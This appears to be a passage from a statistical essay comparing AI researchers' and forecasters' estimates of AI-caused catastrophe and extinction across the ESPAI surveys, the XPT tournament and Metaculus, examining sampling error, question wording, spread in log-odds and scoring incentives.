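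Opinion may also have changed less than the fall in the median suggests. The median could go from 5% to 2% if the share of people answering 5% or more dropped only from 53% to 47%, as long as few people answered 3% or 4%. With samples of about 355 and 373, random variation alone can produce a difference of about seven points in a share near one half.

The means changed less. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 9% to 7%, while that of an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 14% to 16%, so the total for bad outcomes stayed at 23%. Any change was in how severe researchers expected a bad outcome to be, which is what a less powerful machine would affect.

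All this makes the 2% weak evidence of a change of mind. Zhang and colleagues describe their results on this question as consistent with those of 2016. When AI Impacts went back to the original definition in 2022, the median was 5% again. This is consistent with the new wording having lowered the median, but also with a real dip in concern followed by a recovery.

In 2019, 11% of respondents put all of their probability on the two good outcomes, so at least that many gave an extremely bad outcome 0%. The true share was probably higher, because respondents who gave some probability to a neutral or mildly bad outcome could also have given an extremely bad one 0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 11% may have been overconfident.

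### Using 2016 as a baseline

The 2016 survey is a good baseline for tracking the share of researchers who put the probability of catastrophe at 50% or more. Allowing for random variation in its sample of 355, the true share was between roughly 2% and 5.5%. Grace puts the share in 2022 at 9%, far enough outside that range that sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Both surveys used the same question and drew on the same two conferences, so their results are about as comparable as results from different people can be.

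The published figures are much less useful for measuring the overall spread. A median of 5%, a mean of 9% and 3% of respondents answering 50% or more are consistent with a standard deviation anywhere from about 7 to about 22 percentage points. For the lowest value, half of respondents would have to have answered 5% and nearly all the others about 10%. For the highest, half would have to have answered 0%, the top 3% 100%, and most of the rest 5%. Disagreement could therefore make up anywhere from 6% to 56% of the total variance, so the 2016 figures can't show whether that share later rose or fell. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the standard deviation directly.

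The 2016 survey can't serve as a baseline for estimates of extinction risk, because AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction separately until 2022. Grace argues from those later questions, which had median answers of 5% and 10%, that much of the probability on "extremely bad" outcomes was probably meant for something close to extinction. That is a reasonable guess about the 2022 respondents, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 didn't answer those questions.

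Müller and Bostrom's poll is even harder to use as an earlier point in the series. Its overall mean was 18%, so including it would make concern appear to have halved by 2016. Its Greek researchers and most-cited authors gave means of 6% and 8%, close to the 9% and 7% that machine-learning authors gave in 2016 and 2019. The match may be a coincidence, since those two groups had only 55 people between them and the poll defined HLMI differently. Even so, it makes the apparent fall more plausibly the result of a change in who answered than of a change in what AI researchers believed.

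## The survey repeated in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two waves, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those in 2022, but their answers to the survey's oldest risk question were less pessimistic. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Answers to the questions about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed.

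| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) | Answered 10% or more | Answered 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 2016 | about 355 | 5% | 9% | – | – | – | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – | – | 48% | 25% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | – | 38% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, open-ended | 2016 | not asked | | | | | | |
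| | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | – | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 47% | – |
| The same, from loss of control | 2016 | not asked | | | | | | |
| | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | – | – |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 51% | – |
| The same, within 100 years | 2016, 2022 | not asked | | | | | | |
| | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 41% | – |

A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries, though some of these can be narrowed to a range. For example, Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave a nonzero probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% answered 0% for the extremely bad one. That share was 25% in 2022, so it may have risen or fallen.

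### How much the high estimates fell

Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 48% to 38%. The standard error of a share s among n respondents is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 2.1 percentage points for 2022 and 0.9 for 2023. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, so the 10-point drop is more than four standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 5.5 to 14.5 points.

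The fall in the mean is also unlikely to be due to sampling error, even though the standard deviations for this question are missing. The variance of a set of probabilities with mean m can be at most m(1 − m), so the standard error of the mean was at most about 1.5 points in 2022 and 0.6 in 2023. The mean fell by five points, which is about three times the largest standard error the difference could have.

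Because 10% is a common answer, small changes of opinion could have caused much of the drop in the share of respondents at 10% or more. If a tenth of all respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, that share would have fallen by ten points, but the mean would have fallen by only half a point. The other four and a half points of the mean's decline must have come from larger reductions, mostly at the top of the distribution. In Grace's analysis of the 2022 answers, 9% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. In 2023, about 10% gave it at least a 25% chance.

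So the standard deviation probably fell too, though the published figures don't quite prove it. They allow a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 28 points in 2022 and 6 to 19 points in 2023. It could have risen only if the answers followed very odd patterns in both years. Nearly everyone between 10% and 50% in 2022 would have had to answer close to 20%, and the top tenth in 2023 would have had to split between answers of about 25% and about 100%.

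There is much less evidence about the low end. In 2023, 42% of respondents answered below 5%. The 2022 median was 5%, so at most half answered below 5% that year, but the share could have been well under half. About 20% of the 2023 respondents answered 5% or more but less than 10%, and some of them might have answered 10% or 20% if asked a year earlier.

The means for all five outcomes show where the probability went.

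| Mean probability, if HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

From 2022 to 2023, the worst category fell by five percentage points and "on balance bad" rose by only about one, so the total for the two bad outcomes fell from 31% to 27%. The neutral and mildly good categories rose by three points each. In the 2019 survey, the total for the two bad outcomes had stayed the same and only the expected severity had changed.

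Researchers were still less hopeful in 2023 than in 2016, and by then the change showed up in the milder categories. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9% in both years, but the total for the two bad outcomes was four points higher in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

The mean for the worst outcome went from 9% to 14% and back to 9%. The rise took up to six years and the fall took fourteen months, during which AI was advancing quickly and warnings about it were getting more attention. Opinion could have moved this way, for instance if people who used ChatGPT found it less alarming than they had expected. But the same pattern would also appear if something about the 2022 survey had pushed its answers up, or something about the 2023 survey had pushed them down.

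### Venues, question order and dropouts

The most obvious change between the waves was that the 2023 survey invited authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), in addition to the original NeurIPS and ICML. The best comparison of risk estimates would use only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both waves, but Grace and colleagues don't publish a separate risk figure for them. Their comparison of venues covers only forecasts of timing, of which there are nearly forty. Authors from the original conferences differed from the rest by about a quarter of a year on HLMI and about six years on the full automation of labour. Six years is a small difference for an event that the whole sample expected about 93 years away.

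The newcomers could have agreed with the NeurIPS and ICML authors about dates and still given lower estimates of danger. About 58% of those who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Suppose 48% of that group still answered 10% or more, as in 2022. For the overall share to fall to 38%, only about 24% of the other authors could have answered 10% or more. A difference that large seems unlikely, because many of the people involved work in the same subfields and 529 had published at both an old and a new venue. If the gap were 10 points, which would still be substantial, the share among NeurIPS and ICML authors would have been about 42%, and the newcomers would not explain more than half of the drop.

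A change in the order of the questions is harder to dismiss. The 2023 survey added a question about how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, including deepfakes, worsening inequality and authoritarian control. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents read about such risks before any mention of extinction. Considering these milder harms first may have led them to give more probability to "on balance bad" and less to "extremely bad".

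For the order to explain the whole drop, the share at 10% or more would have had to be about 28% in the half that saw the scenarios and 48% in the half that didn't. That would be a very large effect for a list of examples. The mean for "on balance bad" also rose by only one point, which counts against this explanation. Still, the order could account for part of the drop. This is easy to check, because the organisers decided at random who saw the scenarios and have published the anonymised answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts also announced a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, which an outsider could build on.

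Dropouts may also explain part of the drop. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 people who started in 2022 never answered the five-category question. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36% and there would have been no drop. If they resembled the 2023 respondents, which is a more reasonable assumption, the 2022 share would have been about 46% and most of the drop would remain.

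None of these changes looks big enough to have caused the fall alone, but together they could have caused a good part of it, especially if they all worked in the same direction.

### No fall on the extinction questions

Over the same fourteen months, the mean answer to the open-ended extinction question rose by half a point, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Because only 149 people answered it in 2022, the 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. On the loss-of-control question, the mean fell by 1.1 points, with an interval from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of more than 3. Weighting the two changes by their precision gives a combined fall of 0.2 points, give or take 3. These results are consistent with a small decline, but not with a five-point decline like the one on the five-category question.

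By two measures, the spread of extinction estimates barely changed between the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, after it. Both interquartile ranges stayed the same. Disagreement as a share of total variance rose only from 37% to 39% on the open-ended question and from 42% to 43% on the question about loss of control.

Even with the largest standard errors that the published means allow, a gap this big between the two changes would appear by chance only a few percent of the time. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the mismatch between the two kinds of question is real. The main reason for doubt is the small 2022 samples.

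One possible explanation, though the numbers don't fit it well, is that the five-category question is conditional on HLMI and the extinction questions are not. A respondent who became less worried about what HLMI would do, but more confident that it would ever exist, could lower their answer to the five-category question and leave their extinction answers unchanged. To offset a fall from 14% to 9% in the conditional risk, however, they would have to raise their probability of HLMI by more than half, for example from 60% to 93%. Forecasts of HLMI moved earlier between the waves, but a change in when people expect HLMI is little evidence of how many had doubted that it would ever happen.

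The levels of the answers suggest a different explanation. In 2023 the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, while the mean for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI was only 9%. Someone who regards extinction and permanent disempowerment as extremely bad could consistently give the extinction question the higher number only if they thought AI weaker than HLMI was more likely to destroy or disempower humanity than HLMI was. Some respondents may have thought that disempowerment needn't be extremely bad if the machines in charge treated people well. It seems unlikely that either view was common enough to produce a gap of seven points.

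The format of the questions seems a more likely cause. Respondents give a single number on the extinction questions, but on the five-category question every point they give to the worst outcome must come from the others. The format didn't change between 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain the fall on its own. But anything that made the milder outcomes more prominent, such as the list of scenarios, could lower the probability given to the worst outcome on the five-category question without affecting answers to the extinction questions.

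The two means were less than two points apart in 2022 and seven points apart in 2023, which is a reason for caution about the headline result. Fewer researchers gave high probabilities to an "extremely bad" outcome in 2023, and sampling error doesn't explain the drop. But responses to the questions directly about AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity don't support the claim that fewer researchers thought this likely.

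The answers to other questions asked in both waves are no clearer. The survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system may sacrifice whatever its stated objective leaves out, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts reports that the share of respondents who placed this among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2023. The share who thought it unimportant or not a real problem also fell, from 18% to 14%, while the share who called it moderately or very important rose from 61% to 73%.

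Opinion on whether AI could set off an explosive acceleration of technology spread out slightly. The share choosing either the lowest or the highest of the five probability bands rose from 27% to 32%, which could be chance. Support for giving AI safety research more priority barely changed, at 69% and 70%. Views probably did not converge in general, since only one or two of these questions showed convergence.

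### Differences between the three extinction questions

Respondents gave higher answers for loss of control than for AI advances in general, even though the general question covers every case of loss of control. When this first happened, in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, since different people answered each question, or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Noise is less plausible in the larger 2023 samples, where the means were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, which could explain the higher answers.

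The interquartile ranges also hint at a difference that percentage points conceal. Grace and colleagues give their widths but not their endpoints. Since most people answer in round numbers, the endpoints can be guessed:

- A width of 19 points around a median of 5% suggests quartiles of 1% and 20% for the open-ended question.
- A width of 29 points around a median of 10% suggests 1% and 30% for loss of control.
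- The odd width of 19.9 points suggests 0.1% and 20% for the 100-year question.

If these guesses are right, the odds at the upper quartile are about 25 times those at the lower quartile on the open-ended question, 42 times on loss of control and 250 times on the 100-year question. The 100-year deadline would then have cut the lower quartile to a tenth of its value and left the upper one unchanged. This would make sense if the less worried respondents thought any disaster was more than a century away, and the more worried ones thought it would come within a century if it came at all. In percentage points, the open-ended and 100-year questions have almost identical spreads.

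### Optimists and pessimists who hedge

Answers in 2023 varied widely, but many respondents seemed both hopeful and worried about AI rather than firmly on one side. Grace and colleagues classed 68% of respondents as net optimists, meaning that they gave the two good outcomes more probability than the two bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

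Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so about 33% of all respondents were in both groups. Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of the people who saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction also thought that HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly. News reports that "most AI researchers see a 5% risk of catastrophe" and that "most AI researchers are optimistic" could both be accurate, and would largely describe the same people.

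The question's format exaggerates this hedging to some degree. A respondent with no strong view may put something in each of the five boxes, and 5% is a natural small amount, so the 5% threshold counts some people who gave the worst outcome little thought. But 38% of respondents gave that outcome 10% or more, and the same tendency would lead pessimists to put a token 5% on an extremely good outcome.

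Thirty-six percent of the sample gave zero probability to at least one of the two extremes. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the likelihood of outcomes that both sides considered possible. Evidence might narrow that kind of disagreement more easily than a dispute in which each side rules out what the other expects.

### Who gives the high estimates

The choice of group made very little difference to the answer in the 2023 survey, whereas it had made a large difference in Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, and also 5% among people who had taken their first degree in Asia, in North America or elsewhere. The wide range of answers must therefore exist within each of these groups. Region had some effect on the extinction questions, where the median was 10% for those educated in Asia and 5% for those educated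 in North America or Europe.

Seniority made a modest difference when measured by years in the field, but little when measured by citations. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of the whole sample. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in the field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is fair for the citation figures, but the trend with years of experience is steady enough to be worth testing properly.

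One very large difference reported in the paper is almost certainly a mistake. Grace and colleagues divided respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to their table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about it only a little or very little.

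These figures contradict the rest of the paper. Together the two groups would contain about 1,000 people with estimates above 10%, but the entire sample of 2,704 had only about 1,020 people at 10% or more. That would leave about 20 such people among the other 970 respondents, who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, and would make this group far less worried than those who had thought about it either less or more. The paper also gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

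The same table has the opposite problem for extremely good outcomes. It lists 41% of those who had thought most about the question as giving such an outcome more than a 10% chance, yet the group's median elsewhere in the paper is 15%. Both contradictions disappear if the 71% and the 41% were swapped and "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would then be 34% among those who had thought about the question little, about 37% among those in the middle and 41% among those who had thought about it most. Combined, these groups give the published 38% for the whole sample.

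This small difference fits the answers on extinction, where the median was 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less. Grace and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The corrected figures also leave much less to explain, since most of the disagreement is between people who have given the question similar amounts of thought.

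### The missing 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024, but its risk results were still unpublished in spring 2026, so they can't yet be added to the table. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for something newer than the 2023 survey, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts said the same in October 2025.

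Further waves would be especially useful for the five-category question, where results have varied between waves. Another mean near 9%, with about 38% of respondents answering 10% or more, would make 2022 look like the exception. A return towards 14% and 48% would suggest that answers to this question can swing by several points from one wave to the next, and that the fall between 2022 and 2023 is poor evidence of a lasting change. The extinction questions would be a useful check because the 2023 samples are large enough to show even a small change.

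## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran XPT from June to October 2022, while AI Impacts was emailing its 2022 survey to researchers. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, explained their reasoning to one another and revised their numbers. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' answers. XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and it used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe as LEAP.

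| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 |

The two groups' estimates of extinction by 2030 differ the least in percentage points but the most in odds. For extinction by 2100, the gap in percentage points is more than a hundred times wider, but the ratio of their odds falls from about 200 to 8.

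Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate.

The superforecasters' low estimates came partly from doubt that very powerful AI would arrive soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. In a separate survey of XPT participants, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. AI experts would presumably also raise their estimates on that assumption, so the gap between the groups might not close.

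The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters. The 3% median therefore comes from AI experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risks, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

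### The spread within each group

The institute published the individual XPT forecasts, so anyone can measure their spread. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

That ratio depends on only two people, and one careless answer could make it a thousand times larger. XPT participants later recalled careless answers from teammates, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right if the 2050 question includes everything before 2030. Percentiles are less sensitive to such mistakes. The table below combines all participants and leaves out answers of 0%.

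| Cause of extinction by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 5th to 95th, in percentage points | 5th to 95th, in log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 37 | 5.8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.00002% | 0.005% | 1% | 1 | 4.8 |

Even without the most extreme answers at either end, the odds participants gave for AI extinction differed by a factor of more than 600,000. Of the three causes, AI had the most dispersed estimates in both percentage points and log-odds. Estimates for nuclear war were more dispersed than those for natural causes in percentage points, but less dispersed in log-odds.

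Half of the superforecasters' answers lie between 0% and the median of 0.38%, so they appear bunched together on an ordinary percentage chart. Estimates of one in a million and one in 300 look almost the same on such a chart, though they differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

A log scale separates them but cannot show zeros. Seven of the 163 answers on AI extinction were zero, six of them from superforecasters. The table omits zeros, so it understates the spread. For nuclear war, 10 of 161 answers were zero, and for natural causes, 9 of 159. Both shares are above 5%, so including the zeros would put the 5th percentile at zero for those two questions and make the width in log-odds infinite.

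So few of the estimates are zero that the interquartile range can still be measured on a log scale. By that measure, superforecasters differed by several orders of magnitude on every cause of extinction, and most on AI. The AI experts gave higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters, but their estimates were about as spread out. The 14 nuclear experts were an exception, since they differed slightly more on nuclear war than on AI, but a group that small can't support much of a conclusion.

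The AI experts' estimates varied much more for 2030 than for 2100. Two of the 29 gave extremely low estimates for 2100, and the rest were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole agreed more closely about 2100 than any other group, with estimates only one or two orders of magnitude apart, but they also disagreed widely about 2030.

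One reason the gap narrows over longer horizons is that probabilities can't exceed 100%. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 1% by 2030 and 50% by 2100, while an optimist puts it at 0.0001% and 1%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000 for 2030 but only 99 for 2100. The pessimist's estimate has less room to rise, and the optimist can take seriously some dangers by 2100 that seem nearly impossible by 2030.

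People may also find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Few have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, and XPT's organisers found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when they asked for odds instead of percentages. Different expectations about the next few years of AI are a less likely explanation, because *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk.

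The XPT's reading material may have narrowed the spread of estimates somewhat. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% estimates in the material as the extreme and hadn't wanted to go higher. If so, the upper end of the range would have been higher without the list.

### How Metaculus forms an estimate

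XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022, but those on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, continue to change. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and enter a probability. Users can revise or withdraw their forecasts until a question closes, and most of the questions below close around 2100.

Metaculus's headline figure is the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Many questions also show the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets, as in "35% (10% - 60%)". The site hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't sway the rest. After that, users see it unless they turn it off in their settings.

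The community prediction can move without anyone changing their mind. In the site's example, Alex predicts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

The question with the most forecasters is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), which covers every cause and requires that nobody at all be left alive. AI catastrophe has its own set of questions, the Ragnarök series, which splits the risk into steps:

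- Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) is about a fall of that size, from any cause, within five years or less.
- Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a failure of AI would be the cause, if such a catastrophe occurs.
- Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) adds one on whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more, which the series treats as near-extinction.

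A newer question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), uses the same threshold as XPT. The table shows the forecasts for all five questions as the number of forecasters grew.

| Question | Forecasters | Community prediction | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% or more | 368 | 35% | 15% to 50% |
| | 398 | 35% | 10% to 60% |
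| If so, AI is the cause | 384 | 30% | 10% to 66.6% |
| | 433 | 27% | – |
| If AI is the cause, population falls by 95% or more | 226 | 68% | – |
| | 230 | 57% | 24% to 88% |
| | 241 | 45% | 13% to 86% |
| | 299 | 26% | – |
| AI reduces population below 5,000 | 44 | 1% | – |
| | 76 | 2% | – |
| Humans go extinct, from any cause | about 1,700 | 1% | – |

Multiplying the first two steps, 35% and 30%, gives about a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. This is close to the 12% median among XPT's AI experts and about five times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The product is only a rough guide, because different people answered the two questions and a product of medians may not match any one person's view.

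### How the level has moved

In June 2022, Metaculus's Ragnarök questions implied a 3.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.6% chance of near-extinction from AI. By September 2023, these figures had doubled, to 6.2% and 3.4%. Metaculus estimates for nuclear catastrophe also rose, by about half, but those for engineered pathogens fell by about a third, so its forecasters had not become more pessimistic about every risk. Over roughly the same period, the mean probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% to 9%.

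In the latest dated estimate, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points (Growiec and Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)*, 2026).

It is unclear whether 5% is high or low by the site's past standards, because the 2022 and 2023 figures came from the Metaculus Prediction, a separate estimate that gave more weight to users with better records. Its September 2023 figures add up to 3.7% for near-extinction from all causes, while the ordinary community predictions on the same questions implied about 12%. The choice of weights therefore changed the estimate by a factor of more than three, which is more than the change from 2022 to 2023.

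The 2026 figure is higher than 3.7% but much lower than 12%. A fall seems more likely than a rise, because Metaculus retired the track-record version in November 2024. The community prediction for the step from AI catastrophe to near-extinction also suggests a fall, since it dropped from 68% with 226 forecasters to 26% with 299. If the first two steps stay near their values in the table, that change alone reduces the implied chance of near-extinction from AI from about 7% to between 2% and 3%. Growiec and Prettner call their 5% a mean and took it from another website that displays Metaculus forecasts, so it may not have been calculated the same way as either earlier figure.

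The median forecast on the main extinction question has moved within a narrow range in percentage points. It was 1% in an early reading, when the mean was 8%. It later fell to 0.3%, then returned to 1% with about 1,700 forecasters. The rise from 0.3% to 1% more than tripled the odds.

The 5% for near-extinction and the 1% for extinction are fairly consistent. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people. Metaculus forecasters give a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below that number. Multiplying 5% by 22% gives 1.1%. Only 44 people had answered the 400-million question, though, so the close match is partly luck.

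### How the spread has moved

Forecasts on the Metaculus question about a 10% fall in population became more spread out while the community prediction stayed at 35%. The quartiles were 15% and 50% when 368 people had answered, and 10% and 60% when 398 had. The interquartile range grew from 35 to 50 percentage points. The spread also widened in odds, with the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles growing from about 6 to about 14.

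If all forecasts had equal weight, 30 new people among 398 would probably not be enough to cause this change. But Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the new users count for more than their share, as do any older users who revised their forecasts. The change shows that the active forecasters were further apart, and it could have happened even if none of the original 368 changed their minds.

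On the question about a 95% fall, the lower quartile went from 24% to 13% and the upper quartile from 88% to 86% as the number of forecasters rose from 230 to 241. This widened the interquartile range from 64 points to 73. With a quarter of forecasters at 13% or less and another quarter at 86% or more, the median doesn't describe a typical opinion. Forecasters disagree more about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be than about whether one will happen.

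The question with XPT's threshold had an even more lopsided distribution. With 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Ignoring the extra weight Metaculus gives recent forecasts, the lower half contributed at most half a percentage point to that mean, so the upper half must have averaged about 37%. The headline median of 1% does not show that some forecasters thought AI was quite likely to wipe out humanity.

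### Why a platform's spread is hard to compare with a survey's

ESPAI's organisers survey a list of authors and know what share replied. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so a different group forecasts on each one. About 1,700 people had forecast the chance of human extinction from any cause, but only 76 had forecast the chance of AI reducing the population below 5,000. The smaller group gave AI alone a 2% chance, twice what the larger group gave all causes combined. The AI question allows for some survivors, which makes that outcome slightly more likely, but a difference between the groups is a more plausible explanation for the gap.

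will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) has a community prediction of 2%, from 142 forecasters. For that to be consistent with a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, the chance of AGI arriving before 2095 could be at most a half. Yet Growiec and Prettner give 2032 as the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI. Rounding could explain some of the mismatch, since 1% might be 1.4%. Still, nobody has to keep their own answers consistent across questions, and many users answer only one of them.

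Even among forecasters with strong records, estimates can vary widely depending on who takes part. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. People could survive a takeover, so Samotsvety's estimate should be higher, but that probably doesn't explain the full 65-fold difference.

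Seeing the crowd's forecast also affects the spread. A newcomer who would have said 20% may settle on 5% after seeing that the crowd's forecast is 1%. That is sensible if the crowd knows something the newcomer doesn't, but it makes the forecasts less independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among ESPAI's respondents, who answered separately. Someone who thinks the crowd is badly wrong might instead exaggerate to move its forecast, which would widen the spread.

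Forecasts on the site also differ in age. Suppose every user thought the probability was 1% in 2018 and every user thinks it is 5% now, but only half have updated their forecasts. The site's forecasts would range from 1% to 5% even though its users agreed at both times. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An ESPAI wave lasts weeks or a few months, so its answers are all about equally old.

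### Forecasts that nobody can reward

Forecasting sites usually rely on scores that reward people for stating their real beliefs. Under a logarithmic score, a person who believes p and states q receives ln(q) if the event happens and ln(1−q) if it doesn't. The expected score is:

p × ln(q) + (1−p) × ln(1−q)

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p × ln(q) + (1−p) × ln(1−q). This is highest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If the event is human extinction, however, nobody will survive to receive the bad score that a low forecast would earn. A forecaster who cares only about scores they live to see can therefore ignore the first term. The remaining term, (1−p) × ln(1−q), is highest at q = 0, whatever p is. Someone who believes the risk is 30% expects a score of −0.25 from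 reporting 30% and about −0.0007 from reporting 0.1%.

If everyone followed this strategy, forecasts would bunch near zero and the site would show agreement that didn't exist. If only some forecasters did, their forecasts would stretch the lower tail, adding much to the spread in log-odds but very little in percentage points.

Users have noticed the loophole, and one joked in the comments on the extinction question that the optimal strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. The website from which Growiec and Prettner took their 5% also warns that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason. But exploiting the loophole brings no benefit until 2100, and then only if Metaculus still exists and the user is alive and still cares about the points. A bigger problem may be that careful work also goes unrewarded until 2100, since people who spend a week on the question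 wait as long for a score as people who guess in ten seconds.

The XPT's organisers tried to solve this by awarding bonuses through reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what other participants will answer. Those predictions can be checked immediately, and the organisers hoped that people who understand a question well would also be good at predicting how other careful people would answer it. Participants who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of extinction and catastrophe from every source. For AI extinction by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters.

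This is weak evidence that the low estimates are correct, because reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting what the group thinks, and the group could be wrong. Most people use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, so people with low estimates have an advantage in a group where low estimates are common. Pessimists might have scored best if most participants had been pessimistic.

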